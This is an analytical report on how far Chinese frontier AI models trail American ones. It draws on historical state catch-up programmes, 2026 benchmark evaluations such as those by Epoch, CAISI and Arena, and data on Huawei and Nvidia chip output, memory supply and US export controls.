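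China's electric-car industry followed a similar course. Around 500 ventures were founded between 2015 and 2019, according to Wang, and roughly 400 of them closed after subsidies began to shrink. In 2025 BYD, a Chinese carmaker founded before that wave, sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. This is another case in which a wasteful programme ended with a Chinese company in first place, though it doesn't show how much of that result the subsidies caused.

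Catching up is much easier in shipbuilding than in frontier AI. Most Chinese yards built types of ship that had changed little for years, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign that yards learned from one another's experience. The closest parallel to frontier AI would be the most advanced vessels, such as liquefied natural gas carriers. Japanese and South Korean firms held most of the patents for these ships, and Chinese yards had received too few orders for the economists to test whether the yards were catching up.

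### South Korea's heavy-industry drive

South Korea, one of the countries that lost ground to China in shipbuilding, had been a latecomer a generation earlier. In January 1973 President Park Chung-hee launched a drive to build up six industries: steel, other metals, ships, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals. He feared an American military withdrawal and wanted the industries needed to make weapons. Foreign lenders were doubtful. The World Bank had concluded in 1969 that the country had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning it would do better to make other things and import steel.

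Lane (2025), in *Manufacturing Revolutions*, compared the targeted industries with the rest of Korean manufacturing from 1967 to 1986. This method, difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the drive. That assumption is more believable than usual here because the drive began with a security crisis and ended with Park's assassination in 1979, and neither event was a response to how the industries were doing. Lane also used a version of the method to compare Korean industries with the same industries abroad.

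The output of South Korea's targeted industries grew by over 100% more than that of its other industries, and their labour productivity rose by over 15% more. Companies that bought from them also did better. Export gains appeared slowly and were largest after the support had ended, so someone who judged the policy in 1979 would have underrated it. The main tool was credit at interest rates about five percentage points below those on ordinary loans. Lane did not count what the drive cost, and his method can't show whether it made the whole Korean economy richer.

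Korean planners also knew what they were aiming for. They based parts of the drive on a Japanese plan for 1958 to 1968, which showed which industries a country in Korea's position could hope to build. Steelmaking in advanced countries was improving in the 1970s, but a Korean mill could make money without being the best in the world.

### Fixed and moving targets

All of these studies measure progress against firms or industries that got less help, or against a simulation with no help. A programme can do well by that standard yet still leave its country as far behind the leader as before, if the leader has advanced just as much.

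A follower can aim at a fixed target, which is something the leader has already done, such as making steel at a profit. It can also aim at a moving target, which is whatever the leader can do by the time the follower arrives. Suppose a follower is 24 months behind and covers the leader's path at 1.5 times the leader's speed. It reaches the leader's present level in 24 / 1.5 = 16 months, but if the leader keeps advancing at the same speed, the follower needs 24 / (1.5 − 1) = 48 months to draw level. A follower that only matches the leader's speed reaches the fixed target in 24 months but never draws level.

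Steelmaking and cargo shipbuilding technology changed little while Korea and China were catching up, whereas frontier AI keeps advancing. Large effects of state support in those industries are therefore only weak evidence that similar support would close the gap in AI. Catching up with an advancing frontier is also much harder to study statistically, because there is usually one leader, one or two serious followers and no comparison group. That leaves a theory of why latecomers sometimes catch up and a number of historical cases.

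### Gerschenkron's argument for latecomers

The theory comes from Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard. Karl Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed one its own future. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), Gerschenkron called this a half-truth, because starting late may itself cause a country to develop quite differently.

A latecomer can borrow technology that others spent decades developing, but it may lack the private capital, skilled workers and experienced entrepreneurs that helped the first industrial country. Gerschenkron's central claim was that other institutions could substitute for what was missing. England industrialised through markets. Germany, which started later, relied on large banks to raise capital, and Russia, which was further behind, relied on the state. In a review of Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness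 in Historical Perspective*, Fishlow (2003) draws out several predictions. The further behind a country is, the more its government will intervene, the larger its factories will be and the more it will depend on borrowed technology. If the substitutes work, it will also grow faster than earlier industrialisers did.

Parts of Gerschenkron's argument fit Chinese AI well. The study of state venture capital found that private funds clustered in rich coastal provinces, while government funds were over-represented in poorer ones, where they substituted for missing private investors. But Gerschenkron was writing about countries without modern industry, and China has some of the world's largest technology companies. Beijing's own rules also cause part of the country's shortage of private capital.

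Fishlow notes that Gerschenkron paid too little attention to the groups that compete to control an interventionist state, and that he did not make failures central to his theory. The officials who put inefficient state-owned shipyards on the White List are an example of the first problem. A more important limit of the theory for a race is that borrowing technology can bring a follower to the frontier but not past it.

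### The Soviet atomic bomb, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union had a small nuclear programme during the Second World War. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin greatly expanded it and put a committee led by his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge. Soviet scientists already had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos. They tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, years earlier than most American officials had expected.

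Even with the stolen design, the Soviet bomb project took four years. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. The historian David Holloway judges that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying. Stolen knowledge saved time and prevented mistakes, but most of the work was industrial. The state could force that work through with prison labour and first claim on scarce materials.

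The Soviet atomic program also had an unusually stable target, because one working bomb was enough to end the American monopoly, whatever the United States did next. If the goal had been to match the American arsenal, the Soviet Union would still have been far behind in 1949, when the United States had about 170 bombs. The United States tested a hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable two-stage design in 1955.

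### Japan's chip consortium, 1976–1980

In the mid-1970s Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) feared that IBM's next computers would use chips that Japanese firms couldn't make. It brought together Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba in a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the technique of putting a very large number of transistors on one chip. The project cost about 70 billion yen. The government lent the companies about 30 billion of this, which they were to repay from any profits, and they paid the rest themselves.

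The five companies were rivals and did most of the research separately. In a joint laboratory of about a hundred people, they worked on shared problems, such as the quality of silicon wafers and the machines that print circuits on them. This helped create Japanese suppliers of chipmaking equipment, including Nikon, which built a prototype printing machine for the project and began selling a commercial one in 1980. Until then, Japanese chipmakers had depended heavily on American equipment, which they were free to buy.

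By the early 1980s Japanese companies had about 70% of the world market for the newest memory chips, which stored 64 kilobits. They caught up while the technology was still advancing, but it was advancing predictably. Each generation of chip stored four times as much as the last, and everyone in the industry knew roughly what the next one would need. The companies also had customers waiting, including their own computer divisions and the national telephone company.

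It is uncertain how much credit the consortium deserves. Japanese firms already had about 40% of the market for the previous generation of memory chips by the end of 1979, before the project's results could have had much effect, and they were investing heavily on their own. In the early 1990s, South Korea's Samsung overtook Japanese firms to become the largest maker of memory chips, while American firms recovered through a different product, the microprocessor.

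### Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982–1992

MITI's next major computing project, the Fifth Generation project, was an attempt to get ahead of the United States in AI. The plan was to build computers that used many processors at once to draw conclusions from stored facts by logical rules. The government spent about 54 billion yen on it over ten years. Eight companies, including all five from the chip consortium, lent researchers to a new central institute.

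The engineers built much of what they had promised. Their final machines linked hundreds of processors and reached the lower end of the original target range for speed, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so quickly that cheaper, general-purpose computers could do similar work, and the field was losing interest in systems based on hand-written logical rules. In 1992 the government gave away the project's software.

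The project trained researchers in parallel computing and alarmed the American and British governments into funding programmes of their own. But it failed to win Japan the lead in computing, mainly because MITI had committed for ten years to one idea of where computing was going. No one was ahead of Japan in that direction, so MITI could not learn from anyone else's experience that the idea was wrong.

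### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet factories at the time made many models that couldn't share software. At the end of 1967 the Soviet leadership decided to develop a unified family of its own. Officials chose to copy IBM's design, mainly because of the large library of programs already written for IBM's machines, although some leading Soviet engineers objected. Other Eastern bloc countries joined the project in 1969.

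The first copies went into production in the early 1970s. By then IBM had announced the successor, System/370, which Soviet engineers began copying next. They could get IBM machines and manuals, but they couldn't learn how to manufacture good chips or reliable disk drives by copying a computer's logic, and Western export controls limited what they could buy. Their customers were mostly state enterprises that took the computers planners assigned them, so makers were under little pressure to fix faults or provide service.

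The programme gave the bloc thousands of compatible machines and a shared stock of software, but it never came close to catching IBM. It also drew money and engineers away from Soviet designs. It is unclear whether those designs would have done better, because they too would have needed chips that Soviet industry struggled to make.

### What separated the successes from the failures

Two of these four programmes succeeded, but four cases are too few to establish how often such programmes succeed. People remember these four because they ended strikingly well or badly, and a different choice of cases could give almost any rate. The four also differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most.

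| Case | Target | Technical direction | Equipment | Customers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb | Fixed | Known | Built at home at great cost | The state alone | Reached in four years |
| Japanese memory chips | Moving | Largely known | Bought abroad, then increasingly made at home | Many, at home and abroad | Reached, later lost |
| Fifth Generation | Moving | Unknown | Available | Very few | Not reached |
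| Soviet IBM copies | Moving | Known | Poor at home, restricted abroad | Captive state enterprises | Stayed behind |

The same ministry backed both Japanese projects, which involved many of the same companies and had good access to equipment. One used an established approach to develop a product that people already bought, while the other used an untested approach to develop a product that people turned out not to want. This suggests that a state is better at helping companies progress faster with a known approach than at choosing a new one.

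The Soviet bomb and computer projects both had foreign designs to work from. The state needed to succeed only once with the bomb and could spend almost without limit on it. But it had to produce each generation of computers in quantity and then start again on the next, using chips and disk drives worse than IBM's. Designs that were up to date when engineers obtained them were old by the time factories could produce them.

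Like Japan's chipmakers, China's frontier AI developers can see from American products what is possible, and they have demanding commercial customers. But like the Soviet computer makers, they are trying to catch a leader that keeps advancing, without free access to the best equipment. Japan's chipmakers could buy American machines while their own suppliers were still learning, and export controls now deny China's chipmakers much of that help. If the leading AI companies keep their best models to themselves, followers may also find it harder to tell which direction to take, and would have to make more bets of the kind that MITI made, and lost, with the Fifth Generation project.

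## What capability tests say about the size of the gap

In 2026, estimates of how far China's best models trailed America's ranged from a few weeks to about nine months. The estimates varied because new models came out during the year and because testers chose different tasks and converted scores into months differently.

The longest series comes from the research group Epoch AI. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then gives each model the capability score that best fits all its results. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

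Epoch AI measured how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones. For each day, it took the best Chinese model and counted back to when the best American model had last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as a Chinese model first passed the original GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American.

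An average over three years is a poor guide to 2026. Epoch AI's next comparison covered 1 January to 28 May 2026 and compared open-weight models with closed ones. This is a reasonable proxy for comparing China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the leading American ones were closed. Epoch AI found that the open models were four months behind on average, with a capability gap of 8 points.

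### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, estimated the gap at twice that figure in the same spring. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and reported on 1 May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI 2026).

CAISI scores models using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). The chance is 50% when capability equals difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are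 therefore about 14 times DeepSeek V4's, so it should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. DeepSeek V4 scored closest to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

The nine benchmarks gave very different pictures:

| Benchmark | What the model does | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solves hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Rewrites a program in another language | 78% | 44% |
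| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Works out rules from abstract patterns | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixes bugs in real software | 81% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | Answers olympiad and research-level science questions | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Solves competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
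| PUMaC 2024 | Solves competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |

Most of the gap comes from three tests, two of which developers could not have seen in advance. DeepSeek's own report, which used benchmarks the company chose, implied that V4 was only about two months behind. The results may differ because DeepSeek had tuned V4 to well-known tests, or because V4 was weaker at the unfamiliar puzzles and long programming jobs that the two non-public benchmarks measure. CAISI's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

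There are several reasons to be cautious about the eight-month estimate. CAISI gives each of five subject areas equal weight, so the one abstract-reasoning test counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. A different weighting would give a different lag. V4 was also level with the American models in mathematics and far behind in hacking, which a single capability number does not show. CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the puzzles. It gave each model the same token budget on the programming and hacking tasks, although a cheaper model could make more attempts for the same money. CAISI is also part of a government that is competing with China, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes deliberate selection less likely.

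The office next assessed GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with GPT-5.2, which is six months older, and on hacking with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older. The gap appears to have narrowed from eight months to six, but the results don't include the abstract-reasoning test on which DeepSeek did badly. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4.

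### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be true

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

Percentages of such ratings mean very little, because the zero point is arbitrary. Leading models were rated at roughly 1,500 at the time, so 2.7% is about 40 points. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, its predictions would stay the same but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The 40-point difference is meaningful because it predicts vote shares. Under the chess formula, the higher-rated model should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−40/400)) of the votes, or about 56%.

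Voters only slightly preferred the American model, while on CAISI's tests GPT-5.5 had 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a task. The two comparisons used different models, but they differ more in what they measure. Most people ask chatbots questions that any leading model can answer, and vote on clarity and style. CAISI's hardest tasks have right or wrong answers, and the weaker model can't solve many of them.

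The percentage gap is also calculated by dividing the difference in scores by the leader's score, while the lag is that difference divided by the number of points the leader gains each year. If the leader gains only a few points a year, a gap of 2.7% can mean a long lag.

The same problem affects the 3% gap reported in October on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that the Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who calculated the gap had put it at 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May. The trend is more informative than the size of the gap, though only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

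### Turning points into months

The estimated lag in months depends heavily on how points on Epoch's index are converted into time. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) fitted trend lines to the index and found that OpenAI's models were gaining about 14 points a year. At that rate, Epoch's 8-point gap equals about seven months (8 / 14 × 12), but Epoch reported an average lag of four months over the same period.

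The trend line assumes that the frontier rises smoothly, when in fact it rises in steps as companies release models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, is a good example. It scored 151.6 on the index, which put it above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). On 23 April, when the American frontier reached 159.4, someone could have described K2.6 in three ways:

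- It was about five months behind, counting from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first model here to pass its level.
- It was about six and a half months behind, dividing the 7.8-point gap by 14 points a year.
- It was about eight and a half months behind, counting from the release of GPT-5, the older model it had beaten.

Epoch counts in the first way, which gives the shortest lag, and it also allows for error. It repeatedly resamples its benchmark data and recalculates the scores, and it treats an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model beats it in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model can therefore "match" a leader that is probably somewhat better. When Epoch required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six, one month short of the trend line's seven.

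The first-match rule is useful for finding when American companies last had nothing better than today's best Chinese model. A trend line doesn't jump with each release, but it is slow to reflect a real change in the pattern.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. It immediately ranked first on Arena's ranking for building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it also beat Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena's general text ranking at 40% lower cost. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, then published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap and that the gap was now a matter of weeks, according to the Flanders-China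 Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

He was right on one popular scale, the Intelligence Index, which the model-testing company Artificial Analysis publishes and which combines nine benchmarks. K3 scored above Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. The matching method therefore gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, as scaling01 calculated.

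The same blogger found a much longer lag on Epoch's index. Epoch had not yet scored K3, so scaling01 used results published by Epoch and Moonshot to estimate a score of 155.5, with a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. That put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when compared with the models scoring closest to it, and 6.1 months behind when measured against the trend line. The two indexes give different lags largely because they use different tasks. More than half of Artificial Analysis's weighting went to agent work and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Moonshot's announcement listed 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agent work.

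Tests of hacking ability are also evidence against Fedasiuk's claim. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested K3 on 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code into a working attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine, while the best American models achieved it in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated company network with 32 steps to full control, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment covers only hacking and doesn't estimate K3's lag in months.

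In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was six months behind overall, and at least four. That seems more accurate than saying K3 had caught up, because it had done so only in a few commercially important skills, such as web design, and was still months behind in mathematics and hacking.

scaling01 also tried to estimate the lag looking forward. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview to selected users on 7 April 2026, with a converted score of about 161 on Epoch's scale. On the Chinese trend line, a Chinese model would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos. That is almost twice the backward-looking figure, because Chinese scores were rising more slowly than American ones. It also differs from the catch-up time defined earlier, since the trend assumes that American companies keep advancing and that Chinese ones keep learning from them.

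### From September to December 2026

By late summer several measures showed a small gap. In August, K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index, and the leader, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, put open-weight models 4.4 months behind closed ones. It used data from METR, a research group that measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla calculated that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would draw level in roughly a year. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its technology chief called the report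 partly advocacy.

American companies then released stronger models. Artificial Analysis also rebuilt its index on 28 October, giving 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers, and more weight than before to practical agent tasks. The lead of the best closed model over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. Moonshot's new Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

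DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, the model behind the 3% headline three weeks earlier, scored only 32 on the new index. It tied with GLM-5.3 for the highest score of any model whose weights were already public, but Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36. The contrast with DeepSeek's LiveBench result may partly reflect how much the company had practised on public questions, but the new index also covers different skills. K3.1 Pro still came first on one of the index's nine tests, which has models work through tasks on a computer's command line.

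By late November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65 and K3.1 Pro was at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, but this is a journalist's projection based on tighter limits on chips and copying, and nobody seems to have converted the 18-point gap into months. The article also cites Epoch for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and the American frontier, but the Epoch analysis, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, covers only cybersecurity.

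CAISI does not appear to have published an overall assessment of K3 or K3.1 Pro, so the best official figures for general ability are about half a year old. They cover models that Chinese developers have since replaced.

### What the tests miss

Public tests cover only models that outsiders can use. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch, so counting from internal use instead of launch would add six weeks to China's lag at that point. Chinese companies hold models back too. Zhipu, for example, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. But American companies worry more about releasing their strongest systems, so public tests probably understate the American lead.

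Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes tuning models to benchmarks as normal practice across the industry, with many companies buying training data for the tests on which they trail. This distorts the measured gap only if one side does it more. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do, since their models tend to lose ground on private tests, and says its four-month figure may be too low partly for this reason. Distillation could also raise scores more than it raises real ability.

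An average score can hide how often a model finishes a long task. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that UK AISI had already found a somewhat longer gap on such extended attacks than on short exercises.

Rankings also leave out cost, where Chinese models often do better. In August, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, against $2.34 for Claude Opus 5, which scored only 3 points more. The results were more mixed in CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Cost also depends on the effort setting, which is adjustable on most models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on the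 October index at its highest setting than at its lowest, but its cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. A company choosing a model for routine work may therefore see a very different gap from the one at the top of a leaderboard.

### Which way the lag is moving

| Period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch, China and the US | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch, open and closed models | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter rule |
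| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | CAISI, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 by trend line |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, open and closed models | 4.4 months |

The lag clearly shrank after early 2024, when it was 14 months. Since 2025 it has been closer to flat, at somewhere between four and eight months. The table can't show a finer trend, because the choice of method can change the estimate for a single model by three months or more.

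Repeated measurements by the same organisation are a better guide, but their results conflict. CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months to six, though its tests changed in between. UK AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in hacking through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind in mid-2026. Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models rose slightly. It averaged three months up to October 2025 and was four months in early 2026.

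None of these repeated measurements covers the last quarter of 2026, when the gap appears to have widened. The evidence for that widening is a single index whose questions had just changed and a run of American releases that Chinese developers have had little time to respond to. The lag always grows after a major American release and shrinks after a Chinese one. K3's drop from third place to ninth in two months was partly due to this cycle.

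The best American models are almost certainly ahead of the best Chinese ones, and Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently found this. A reasonable estimate of the lag is about half a year, though nine months would not be surprising for December. It is much less certain whether the lag is now growing.

The gap in capability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Mowshowitz wrote that K3's lag was fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now". On Epoch's scale, scaling01 found that Anthropic's models were gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it. A six-month lag is a gap of 7 points at OpenAI's pace of 14 points a year, and more than 12 at Anthropic's pace of 25.

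## What records of chips, power and money show

China's best models are about half a year behind America's, but its supply of computing power is much further behind. Epoch AI compares the two countries' leading chip designers, Huawei and Nvidia, by measuring their output in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated processing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. In 2026 Huawei will make an estimated 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million much more powerful chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output will therefore have slightly less than 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of the margin of error.

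### How large the chip gap is

Anthropic also gives a figure of 4% for 2026, falling to 2% in 2027. Both numbers come from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire took the computing power of each chip from the two companies' published roadmaps and multiplied it by assumed production. Anthropic uses the figures from his high case, which assumes Huawei makes twice as many chips as in his median case.

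| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing output in 2026 | Share in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | under 3% | 1% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 4% | 2% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | just under 4% | about 1% with only Chinese-made memory |

Neither McGuire nor Anthropic is neutral. McGuire was arguing against selling China better chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls. But the figures they chose are generous to Huawei, and Epoch AI reached similar ones by a different method, adding up how much memory Huawei could obtain for its chips.

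Comparing two companies does not measure the gap between two countries, because Nvidia sells around the world, Google and Amazon design their own chips, and China has other chipmakers. One of these, Cambricon, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to House committee testimony by Brookings researcher Chan (2026). Global Times reported that China's total AI computing power was 2,592 exaflops at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual Chinese convention, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. Nvidia will ship nearly nine times that much computing power in 2026 alone.

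Anthropic also cites a study that forecasts the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its controls. The forecast covers all the compute each side could use, including chips that Chinese companies import, which may be why this ratio is smaller than the roughly 25-fold gap between Nvidia's output and Huawei's.

### Why China makes so few AI chips

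A lithography machine prints circuits onto a silicon wafer with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and allows more errors. Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million.

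The extra passes also reduce yield, the share of chips that work. Yield falls quickly as chips get bigger, because one defect can ruin a whole chip. If defects land at random, at 0.3 per square centimetre, a 665-square-millimetre piece of silicon, the size in Huawei's main 2025 chip, has a e^(−0.3 × 6.65), or 14%, chance of having none. A 400-square-millimetre piece has a 30% chance. Huawei moved from the larger size to the smaller one for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, probably to improve yield. The smaller pieces leave less room for circuits, and the best version of the Ascend 950 has about half the processing power of an H100.

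The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 1.5 million chips shows how scarce it is:

- 750,000 use slower memory, which suits them to reading users' prompts, the first stage of running a model.
- 430,000 use Korean HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM.
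- 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese HBM production is growing fast, and Nvidia's advantage in memory supply should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold by 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from almost 3-fold to 9-fold. The two advantages multiply, so in 2028 Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power as Huawei would if it relied on Chinese memory.

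Experts disagree about which limit matters most. Chan told Congress in April that the main bottleneck was capacity to make advanced processors. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expected SMIC's capacity to stop being the constraint. It forecast that SMIC's advanced production would grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If so, building more processor factories will do little for Huawei until the memory supply catches up.

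China is trying to make all of this equipment itself. Chan notes that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese contacts thought a usable one was about five years away. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that competing with ASML would take at least a decade.

### What Washington sells and what Beijing refuses

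In December 2025 President Trump relaxed the export controls by agreeing to let Nvidia sell China the H200, an older AI chip with over six times the processing power of the best Nvidia chip China could buy before. The Commerce Department has reviewed applications case by case since January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: sales to China could not exceed half of sales to US customers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the chips incurred a 25% tariff as they passed through the United States. Nvidia also wanted to sell China its newer Blackwell chips, but the administration never agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

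Nvidia and its American rival AMD asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved more than 879,000, according to government records described in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it wanted, while Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of about 950,000, according to Eastland and Ford in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*.

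In July a US official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached the mainland (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

By then about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong could do about two thirds as much computing as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. China is therefore short of chips partly because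 Beijing has chosen to depend less on American technology.

### Renting American chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent many chips abroad that they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to a 2023 rule that barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" based in China. The rule did not specify whether this included renting out computing time, and data centres serving Chinese customers spread through Southeast Asia.

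The US government moved to close this gap on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that will give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s, which is tiny by the standards of frontier training. Most exports of these chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, even without a Chinese customer. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so the rule's effect depends on how many it approves.

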